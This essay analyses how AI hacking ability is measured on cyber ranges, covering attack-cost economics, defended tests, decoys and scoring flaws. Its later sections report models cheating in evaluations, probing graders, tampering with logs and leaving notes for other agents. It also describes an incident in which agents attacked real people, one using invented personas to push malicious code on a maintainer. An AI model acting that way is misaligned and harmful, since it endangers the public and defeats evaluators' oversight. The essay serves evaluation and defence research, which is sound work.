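The agent's task in The Last Ones is to copy data out of one protected database, and in Zero Energy it was to recover one password hash. An intruder in a real company often has to work out what is worth stealing and where it is, and may not know whether a promising file is genuine or a decoy. Some agents in AgentCyberRange failed at a small version of this when they took over a wiki server but didn't search the wiki properly.

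This gap probably matters less for ransomware than for spying. Control of a company's administrator accounts, which is close to the goal in Zero Energy, lets a ransomware gang do great damage, and the gang can encrypt files without reading them. Language models are also well suited to sorting through documents. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists searching large data stores for sensitive documents among the ways attackers had already tried to use AI.

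### The stages that ranges skip

A range also leaves out most of the work before and after the break-in. An attacker has to choose a victim, set up the computers and accounts from which to attack, and turn the result into money. To estimate the resources each stage of an attack requires, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take a colleague of median skill, working without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the Equifax breach.

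On average, weaponisation accounted for 36 per cent of the cost, reconnaissance for 19 per cent and delivery for 8 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of the cost came before the attacker's code ran on any target machine. Lateral movement falls in the last stage of the kill chain, actions on objectives, which accounted for 18 per cent. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation in which that stage was unusually expensive, the figure was 11 per cent.

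This is some of the critics' best evidence, though it comes from ten people's estimates of attacks the researchers chose for their exceptional impact. For large data breaches, which are closer to what The Last Ones simulates, the costly stages were more evenly spread. Weaponisation also includes writing exploits, and the Astra models did similar work in Zero Energy.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that tests of AI often leave out evasion and persistence (keeping access over time). A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year needs both. A thief may need much less persistence, since an attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would be over within a day.

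Criminal groups can also do the parts that an agent cannot, since they already know how to negotiate a ransom and launder the proceeds. The missing stages therefore count heavily against the claim that AI could run a criminal operation by itself, but much less against the claim that it could help people who already run one.

### Ability and risk

Even a test on a perfect copy of a company's network would measure only what an agent can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm would follow. They think attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little expertise, and gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. They argue that the harm depends on who adopts the tool, whether it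 makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets less skilled people carry out attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, or tricking people with fraudulent messages. By 2023, language models could write convincing emails very cheaply, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing that year. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. The difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption of language models could also explain the figures. Convincing emails may even be the wrong thing to test. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers deliberately write unconvincing ones to find the most gullible victims.

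Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tested three leading models of the time as an attacker's assistant, using 100 technical questions, none of which concerned lateral movement. The models agreed to answer at least 90 per cent of the questions and got between 33 and 55 per cent right. The pair nevertheless rated the risk as moderate, because the help mostly sped up known techniques and would not let a complete beginner carry out a whole attack.

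Lukošiūtė and Swanda's general argument is sound, but it is less reassuring about ranges than about phishing emails. Intruders already depend on the lateral movement that ranges test, and it takes skilled labour. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggested that ransomware work after the break-in might be relatively easy to automate, and thought that a freely available tool for it would raise the risk considerably. They wrote this in February 2025, more than a year before any model completed The Last Ones.

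Their conditions for adoption help in interpreting the Zero Energy results. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheap to run, and an attacker could run many copies at once. OpenAI's public safeguards make it harder to misuse than the test suggests, but comparable open-weight models may follow soon. Haigh cautions, according to Help Net Security, that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. By these criteria, the risk has risen since 2025, and how much further it rises depends largely on open models and on detection.

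Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that broad testing might serve as an early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. But The Last Ones is a fair example of such a warning. AISI had the range running while every model still failed it, so AISI could see when that changed.

### Cheaper attacks without a finished chain

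A low range score isn't necessarily reassuring either. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it sharply cuts the cost of stages that used to need a lot of time or skill. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each, which their survey of experts defined as any stage that made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost. Evaluators can test a model on those stages and estimate how much it would save an attacker.

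Suppose a criminal group spends $30,000 (an invented figure) on each attempt to extort money from a company. It then starts using a model that has never completed a range. The model always gets stuck partway through the network, and a person has to take over.

| Stage | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and researching a victim | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Preparing tools and infrastructure | $10,000 | $4,000 |
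| Getting in | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Moving through the network | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Stealing data and collecting a ransom | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $18,000 |

If one attempt in ten succeeds and brings in $250,000, the average attempt brings in $25,000. Without the model, the group loses an average of $5,000 per attempt and would probably find other work. With it, the group makes an average of $7,000 per attempt, and a budget of $90,000 pays for five attempts instead of three.

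This model would never complete the range. Partial credit might show the $2,000 saving inside the network, but three-quarters of the total saving comes from the first two stages, which the range doesn't include.

A model that always completes the range, at a cost of $200, but is no help with anything else would cut the cost of an attempt to $22,200, so the group would make only $2,800. Despite its perfect score, it would be less useful to these criminals than the model that always failed. Real models are unlikely to be so lopsided, since one that can cross a network alone can probably also help to prepare the tools.

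The example assumes that the model doesn't change the group's success rate. If the model's clumsy actions set off alerts and fewer than 7.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, the group would lose money again even at $18,000 an attempt, which a measure of cost alone wouldn't show.

Rodriguez and colleagues' own test results are now mostly of historical interest. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private tasks, and they judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. It solved 40 per cent of the tasks on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6 per cent of those on exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern in Irregular's tests. It solved all the single-skill tasks on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but evasion remained its weak point. The two sets of tasks may differ considerably, but the results suggest that the main limitation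 is shifting from breaking in to staying unnoticed.

In May 2025, Britain's NCSC also judged that AI would almost certainly keep making "elements" of intrusions more effective and efficient, and so make intrusions more frequent and intense. Its latest annual report, as quoted by ITPro, describes attacks as "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute". Both judgements could be true even if no agent can complete a whole attack alone.

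Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked evaluators to report economic figures, and a rough comparison of agent and expert costs is possible for The Last Ones. Rodriguez and colleagues valued an expert's time at $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, so the range's 20 hours of expert work would cost about $5,000. An agent that finished the range in three of ten attempts would cost the same per completion even at $1,500 an attempt. Criminals presumably pay experts less than Google does, so they would save less by using an agent.

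## Whether agents succeed when a network is defended

An agent that costs a fraction of an expert's wage is still poor value if defenders remove it from the network halfway through an attack. Published tests rarely include defenders who could do this, and the tests with defenders have mostly used AI systems in that role.

### Kinds of defence

Strong passwords, prompt patches and firewalls between subnets harden a network, making each step of an attack more difficult whether or not anyone is watching. Automated protection software monitors the network for malicious activity and blocks it or raises an alert, but leaves further investigation to somebody else. An active defender, either a person or an AI system, follows the attack as it happens and decides how to respond, for instance by isolating a machine or changing the administrators' passwords.

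Capita had automated protection, but nobody acted on its alert in time. Zero Energy had hardening as well, and again nobody to respond.

In April, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It planned ranges with both endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy delivered only part of that plan, and the missing part determines whether an agent's mistakes have consequences.

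### The cost of a failed try

Suppose each try at a step works half the time. An agent that can retry without penalty or limit will eventually complete a 32-step chain. It will need 64 tries on average, including 32 failures.

Now suppose that each failed try carries a 5 per cent chance that a defender catches the agent and expels it for good. Each try then has a 50 per cent chance of success, a 47.5 per cent chance of failing unnoticed and a 2.5 per cent chance of ending the attack. The agent tries again after an unnoticed failure, so it passes each step with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 95.2 per cent. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps falls to about 21 per cent.

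More generally, if each try works with probability p and each failure gets the agent caught with probability c, an agent that keeps trying until it is caught completes n steps with probability [p/(p + (1 − p)c)]ⁿ. This table gives that probability for 32 steps.

| Chance that a try works | 1% risk per failure | 5% risk per failure | 20% risk per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 21% | 0.3% |
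| 90% | 97% | 84% | 49% |

Reducing the risk of detection per failure from 5 to 1 per cent would raise the agent's chance of success from 21 to 73 per cent. An agent that was no quieter but more accurate would do even better, because it would fail fewer than four times on average instead of 32. Agents may therefore become harder to stop as their hacking improves, even if they are no better at avoiding detection.

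That works only if successful actions look normal. If every attempt carried the 5 per cent risk, including successful ones, even an agent that never failed an attempt would finish only 19 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that each try is independent of the ones before it. In practice, an agent that lacks the skill for a step will fail repeatedly and increase its risk of detection each time. A defender who has seen one alert may look harder at the next, or may have seen so many false alarms that they ignore both.

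It also assumes that the defender expels the agent as soon as it is detected. If the agent could complete another 16 steps after detection, only detection during the first 16 steps would stop it, and its chance of finishing would rise from 21 to 46 per cent.

### The same networks with and without a defender

The simplest way to measure a defender's effect is to run the same attack with and without one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* does this, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and AI agents as the defenders. The researchers came mainly from Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and CYBER RANGES, which sells ranges for military and corporate exercises.

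The first tests were one-hour attacks on two fairly simple networks. On a six-host network modelled on the Equifax breach, the attacker captured all six flags when nobody defended it. When a defender protected one of the two web servers, the attacker went in through the other and still captured four. On a 30-host network, the attacker captured 20 flags without a defender and between 18 and 21 when a defender protected a single machine. When defenders controlled every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network. One defender with access to all the machines was enough to prevent any captures, and cost between $1.31 and $6.41.

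This result is less decisive than it looks, because the defenders won on the larger network by setting the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A company that did this would shut down its own business. The test counted only captured flags, so the outage did not count against the defenders.

The researchers then used two professional ranges. One simulates a technology company with about 20 hosts. The other is a military intelligence exercise that simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 hosts between them. The defender got a map, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. In some runs the defender was Opus 4.6, and in others it was alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics.

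| Range | Defender | Length of attack | Hosts taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 |
| Military | None | About 48 hours over several sessions | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 hours 53 minutes | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 hours 39 minutes | 0 |

On the enterprise range, the defender, Opus 4.6, changed all the domain's passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, found a record of the password changes and read a new administrator password from it. The defense made the attack three times as long, but the attacker still took control of the domain.

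On the military range, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for the next six hours to get around the blocks but failed.

The military result, 16 hosts taken without a defender and none with one, is less impressive than it looks because the attacker had about seven times as long when the network was undefended. In one undefended session of just over four hours it took only three hosts, and in another of more than 11 hours it took eight. The alias2-mini run also raises doubts about how much the defender contributed. That defender put firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the network's firewalls, and the attacker still made no progress. The researchers attribute the attacker's failure mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place.

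They ran each combination of range and defender only once, so the table can't show how often a defender would win.

### Twenty attacks in the style of known groups

In June 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers ran a larger study on the same two ranges (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups that analysts link to governments: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China and the Lazarus Group from North Korea. Each imitation attacked each range twice, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with alias2-mini defending, for a total of 20 experiments. Each experiment lasted about six hours, including the defender's half-hour head start.

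The researchers counted all ten attacks on the enterprise range as compromises, in which attackers took between 2 and 12 hosts, and all ten on the military range as successful defences or stalemates. This pattern held whichever model defended, but the damage varied. On the enterprise range, attackers took an average of 4.6 hosts when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did.

The split is slightly less clear than it appears. The study defined a compromise as control of the domain or of at least three hosts taken through lateral movement, but one of the ten enterprise compromises it counted involved only two firewalls. On the military range, one attacker took two hosts after the defender's session had ended.

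Detecting the attacker quickly made little difference. The fastest detection took eight minutes, on the enterprise range, and the attacker still took all 12 hosts it could find, including the defender's own machine. In another enterprise run, the attacker controlled the domain within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. On the military range, one defender missed an attacker that made more than 80,000 password guesses, but the attack still failed.

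Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout determined the outcome, and that the defender's most useful action was changing default passwords before the attack began. If they are right, the experiments are mostly evidence about hardening, even though each had an active defender.

The evidence about passwords is more convincing than the evidence about layout. The enterprise network had seven segments, although the study calls it flat. Its firewalls and monitoring tools still had their default passwords, and in eight of the ten runs the attacker used such passwords to take over the software the defender used to manage its machines. A boundary between subnets does little to stop an attacker who controls the management software on both sides of it. The military range had both stricter boundaries and stronger passwords, so comparing the two ranges cannot show which mattered more.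 The ten attacks on each range are also much better evidence about those two networks than about networks in general.

Some of the defenders made things worse. One left a readable password on a workstation while trying to secure it, and the attacker found and used the password. Another caused five incidents by tightening settings too aggressively. Others locked themselves out.

The attackers were also noisy. None disguised their traffic or removed their traces, although some of the groups they imitated are known for doing so. Defenders mostly spotted them by their scanning and password guessing. Attackers came closest to stealth when they took over the defender's management software, because their commands then looked like ordinary administration. A more careful attacker might have done better on the military range, and so might a newer model. Opus 4.6 completed only half of the steps on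 The Last Ones on average and is far behind the Astra models.

Alias Robotics has an interest in the results because it makes one of the defending models and the framework both sides used. However, the results don't especially favor its model, which lost about twice as many hosts as Opus 4.6 did on the enterprise range.

### Breaking in and staying hidden

Irregular's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra, carried out with OpenAI, is more recent but narrower. Part of it used 22 self-contained tasks in three subjects.

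| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It succeeded every time in the subjects other than evasion, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. There must have been at least five evasion tasks for it to average 52 per cent on them despite failing two every time. The average therefore combines those two failures with considerably better results on the rest, and doesn't mean the model had an even chance on each task.

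GPT-6 Astra's 52 per cent score on the evasion tasks is not its chance of getting past a security team. Irregular does not describe the tasks, which could involve anything from hiding a program from antivirus software to moving data without raising an alert. A real intrusion might also require the agent to evade detection several times. If it had to do so at three points, with an independent 52 per cent chance at each, it would succeed at all three about 14 per cent of the time.

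GPT-6 Astra's greater accuracy would help it in the detection formula even if it were no better at evasion, because it would make fewer failed attempts for a defender to notice.

AISI has tested agents against real monitoring software, though with nobody responding to it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live version but no real data. The goal was for an agent starting with an ordinary researcher's access to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

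One model found a five-step chain that led to other users' work and data, using less than £150 worth of tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of their more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to assume other credentials.

This was a working system with no planted attack path, so it provides better evidence about detection than most cyber ranges do. AISI reports what the software flagged but did not test whether anyone would have acted on the alerts in time. Its staff ran the exercise, so it was unlikely to surprise them.

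Agents that criminals and states already use appear to be noisy too. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) covers official advice on "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made software that lets AI models carry out attacks. It reports that these tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends looking for sudden bursts of activity, and Ireland's cyber security centre suggests setting traps, which fast and methodical tools are likely to run into.

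### Decoys

A decoy is a fake machine, account or file that legitimate users have little reason to touch, so an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm than an alert from a busy server. Decoys should work well against agents that try everything, and the agents in AgentCyberRange spent many actions on machines that had nothing to exploit.

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy and defence contractor, reports that such methods cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 per cent in its own tests. The company sells a decoy system of this kind, Vellox Labs Guile. According to ExecutiveBiz, it introduced the system alongside a report warning about AI attackers, which covers tests of 18 American and Chinese models and concludes that a leading model can go from initial access to full control of a network without human direction.

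Guile plants false signals around a network to lead an agent away from valuable systems. It records how the agent responds and can use the customer's existing endpoint software and firewalls to contain the agent. It combines automated protection with active defence, since it can act without waiting for a person.

The 95 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the success rate before the decoys were added. A 95 per cent cut could be a fall from 60 per cent to 3 per cent, or from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. ExecutiveBiz reports neither the original rate nor the number of attempts.

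A reduction of that size is at least plausible. In the 32-step example, suppose decoys gave each failed try a 10 per cent chance of getting the agent expelled. An agent whose tries succeeded half the time would then finish about 5 per cent of its attacks, compared with all of them if it could retry without risk. An agent whose tries succeeded 90 per cent of the time would still finish about 70 per cent. The same decoys could therefore stop almost all of one model's attacks but only about 30 per cent of another's.

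Attackers can also adapt to a widely used decoy product by buying it, studying it and instructing their agents to distrust anything that resembles its signals. A convincing test would include agents that expect decoys, and would measure how often they mistake a real machine for a fake one. Even an agent that recognised most of the decoys might lose a lot of time checking which machines were real.

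### Human security teams

None of these tests put an agent up against a skilled human security team, so they don't show whether a model could evade one. Haigh's caution that Zero Energy doesn't show a model could do so still applies.

The AI defenders are a poor substitute for a human security team, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. They could change settings on many machines within minutes, and they had half an hour to prepare for an attack that was certain to come. A human team has to watch for months without knowing whether anything will happen, while ordinary staff set off false alarms. But experienced people would probably hesitate to make every server unreachable, and they might notice an attacker using the management software in a way that no colleague would.

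The main worry is that agents may move faster than defenders can respond. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted by Help Net Security, says an alert can arrive in seconds but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." A team that took an hour could still have interrupted the fastest run on Zero Energy, which lasted more than five hours, if it had been alerted early on. In the 84-minute takeover of the enterprise range, the team would have needed an alert within the first 24 minutes. Help Net Security also describes attacks that go from foothold to data theft in minutes. To stop those, defenders would have to let software isolate machines without human approval, and accept that it will sometimes cut off a colleague.

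## Whether a solved range shows the ability it was built to test

A range, defended or not, gives misleading results if an agent can reach the goal without the skills the range was meant to require. Completing a task proves only that the agent has the abilities it used. That limit applies to the common view, expressed in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a model has the ability. An agent that takes the database in the five-machine network through the stray firewall rule has shown that it can exploit a database, but not that it can pivot.

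NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

NIST's AI centre, CAISI, found cases of cheating when it searched its old test records in 2025. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3 per cent of attempts. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known software flaw, the figure was 4.8 per cent. Some of those agents overwhelmed the server until it stopped responding, and got full marks because the scoring system counted an unresponsive server as a success.

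### AISI's count of cheating attempts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined this behaviour in AISI's own hacking tests, where nobody had prompted the models to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model took it to reach the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit.

All five models tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model. With that many runs, the differences among OpenAI's three models could easily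 be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

Another language model counted the cases by reading the record of each run. It may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The tested models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer.

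Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was little help, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more useful. Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87 per cent of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent of its cases. Some models considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

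These are rates of attempted cheating, and most attempts may have gained the model nothing. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results contain no undetected cheating. This assurance depends on how well the review catches cheating, because AISI wouldn't know about any it missed.

Even a low rate of attempted cheating matters when a range score is based on ten attempts. At Mythos Preview's rate, there would be about a 56 per cent chance of attempted cheating in at least one of the ten. Attempts at a range are also long, which gives a model more opportunities to cheat. If one of three successes depended on a shortcut, the score would fall from 30 to 20 per cent.

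### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

An evaluator who finds cheating has to decide how to treat those runs, and that decision can affect the result more than anything the model did honestly. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, using a 50 per cent success rate instead of the 80 per cent that AISI uses. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

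| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts them as failures, but it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore extrapolated from a curve of success rate against task length that has hardly begun to fall.

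Discarding the doubtful runs can badly distort the score. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy range and ten at a hard one. It completes the easy range honestly every time. On the hard range, it reaches the goal by cheating eight times and fails honestly twice. Counting the cheating as success gives 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent, and counting it as failure gives 50 per cent. Discarding the cheating runs leaves 10 successes in 12 attempts, or 83 per cent, because all the discarded runs were on the hard range. METR had a similar problem when discarding cheating attempts left it with no data for several of its informative long tasks.

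Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that finds a shortcut may never try the long route, even if it could have completed it. The score is then closer to a minimum than to an estimate. To find out what the model can do without cheating, the evaluator has to close the loophole and run the test again.

### Flags without a demonstrated exploit

A badly designed task may give its answer away even to an agent that breaks no rules. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 CTFs. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For each flag, two AI judges checked the record for evidence that the agent had really attacked the target before the flag appeared. Between 62 and 87 per cent of the flags passed this check, depending on the benchmark.

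Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 per cent. It also changed which models looked best, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The fall in scores overstates how many flags were undeserved. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of these flags itself, as a person might solve a simple cipher on paper, and that only nine came from its training or earlier exposure. If the stricter scoring removed about a fifth of the 1,056 flags, or roughly 210, these 115 would be more than half of those removed. Many of the rest came from targets that revealed the flag without any demonstrated exploit.

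In a range, a reviewer could identify such an agent by its missing takeovers, but only by checking for them. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that judged each flag by the command that produced it. It marked 28.2 per cent of the properly earned flags and 29.0 per cent of the unsupported ones as suspicious. The detector could not tell the two apart because the same command can produce a flag through sound analysis in one run and by luck in another.

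### Published solutions

Competitors often publish write-ups of how they solved CTF challenges. *CTFusion* (2026) distinguishes looking up a write-up during the test from having memorised it in training. Milner and colleagues report that agents in the study scored 14.4 per cent on a reused set of challenges and 6.3 per cent on challenges from live competitions. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

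Neither comparison isolates cheating, because the live challenges may have been harder and searching the web has honest uses, such as looking up how software works. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that did not, and found no sign of inflated scores. Models tended to do worse on the challenges with solutions, but these were earlier models, and the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

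CAISI found only four cases on Cybench of a model solving a challenge by finding its solution online, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's older o3. Both models were among the more capable agents in its records, and no weaker model managed it. Published solutions therefore seem to be a growing problem for tests that give agents internet access. There is weaker evidence that memorised solutions inflate scores.

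AISI's main ranges are private, so there should be no walkthrough for agents to find. But in July 2026, some of its agents began leaving help for one another on the open internet.

### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of these runs acted outside the test, against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

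In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

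In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within its scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond their scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI's follow-up in October made a simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the attack. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI told it the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent of theirs, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

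One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. This undermines the test's statistics as well as its security, because the confidence intervals for range scores assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't when an agent starts with another agent's notes.

### Realism against containment

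Internet access makes a range more realistic, since a human attacker can look things up and download software. It also lets the agent find published solutions and puts the public at risk from the agent. Cutting off access removes both problems, but leaves the agent with fewer resources than a real attacker, so a success is stronger evidence of ability and a failure is harder to interpret. The Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, so the lack of internet access doesn't weaken that result.

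After the incident, AISI decided to add fine-grained network controls to its ranges, which its other tests already had, and to require a positive reason for giving an agent internet access. It also began introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI will run its future evaluations without internet access, but AISI did not say this in its own statement. Local copies of common tools could replace some of what an agent loses offline, but the agent still couldn't research an unfamiliar product.

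Evaluators can also believe a test is isolated when it isn't. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A fictional target in one challenge happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Anthropic found four incidents of its own in tests from one outside partner, and in each the model had been told it had no internet access when it did.

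Such a promise makes the model's behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic first thought its models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

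Evaluators can also lose access to models because of poor containment. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations after the incidents. Tighter containment may make a test somewhat less realistic, but that is better than being unable to test the newest model.

### Shortcuts that real attackers could take

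If a model uses a forgotten firewall rule to skip three machines in a range, its success doesn't show that it can pivot, because it didn't have to. The success does help answer whether the model could reach the goal in such a network. For that question, the common reply to worries about cheating, that real attackers don't follow rules either, is a good one, since an intruder who used the same shortcut would still have compromised the company.

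It also matters whether a real network would contain the shortcut. CAISI includes this criterion in its definition of solution contamination, which covers information that would not be available in the setting the evaluation imitates.

| Shortcut | Evidence that the model could reach the goal in a similar real network | Evidence that it can pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten firewall rule that leads straight to the target | Yes | No |
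| A default password on an internal machine | Yes | Yes, if the agent moves through that machine |
| A walkthrough of the range found online | No | Very little |
| A flag left in the test's configuration files | No | No |
| An attack on the computers running the test | No, although it may show hacking skill | No |

The router fault in Zero Energy belongs in the same category as the forgotten firewall rule. Deceiving the maintainer of an open-source project is harder to classify. Criminals do this, so an agent that tries it is being realistic, and a score that records only a failed run leaves out worrying behaviour. But AISI had no right to let an agent do it to a stranger. A range can include simulated people for an agent to deceive. An evaluator can also report attempts to leave the range separately from the score, since combining them in one number would make a reckless model look either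 more skilled or less dangerous than it is.

### Checks on a result

An evaluator should confirm that a task is solvable before treating a model's failure as informative. If a range has a planted path, a person or a script can check this by following the path from start to finish. AISI could not do this for Zero Energy, which had no planted path. An impossible task may also lead a model to cheat. In AISI's cheating study, one model faced a task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, and it eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

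Evaluators also need to check the transcripts for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes AI reviewers that work from a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark and can also flag unintended solutions that aren't on the list. People then checked the successful cases that the paper reports. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts after its incident.

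Review on this scale can still fail. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four incidents. Anthropic later tested a monitor that read models' reasoning, and the monitor too accepted Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated. Reviewers should therefore rely mainly on what the agent did and what the target returned, as Milner and colleagues' judges did. The logs should also be inaccessible to the agent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had tried to tamper with theirs.

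Isolating a range from the internet protects the public and makes the result more reliable, because the agent can't look up a walkthrough or another agent's notes. It doesn't prevent the agent from using solutions the model learned in training. To prevent that, evaluators need new ranges, or at least a private one whose passwords, addresses and layout change between runs, so that an agent working from memory would try the wrong password on the wrong machine.

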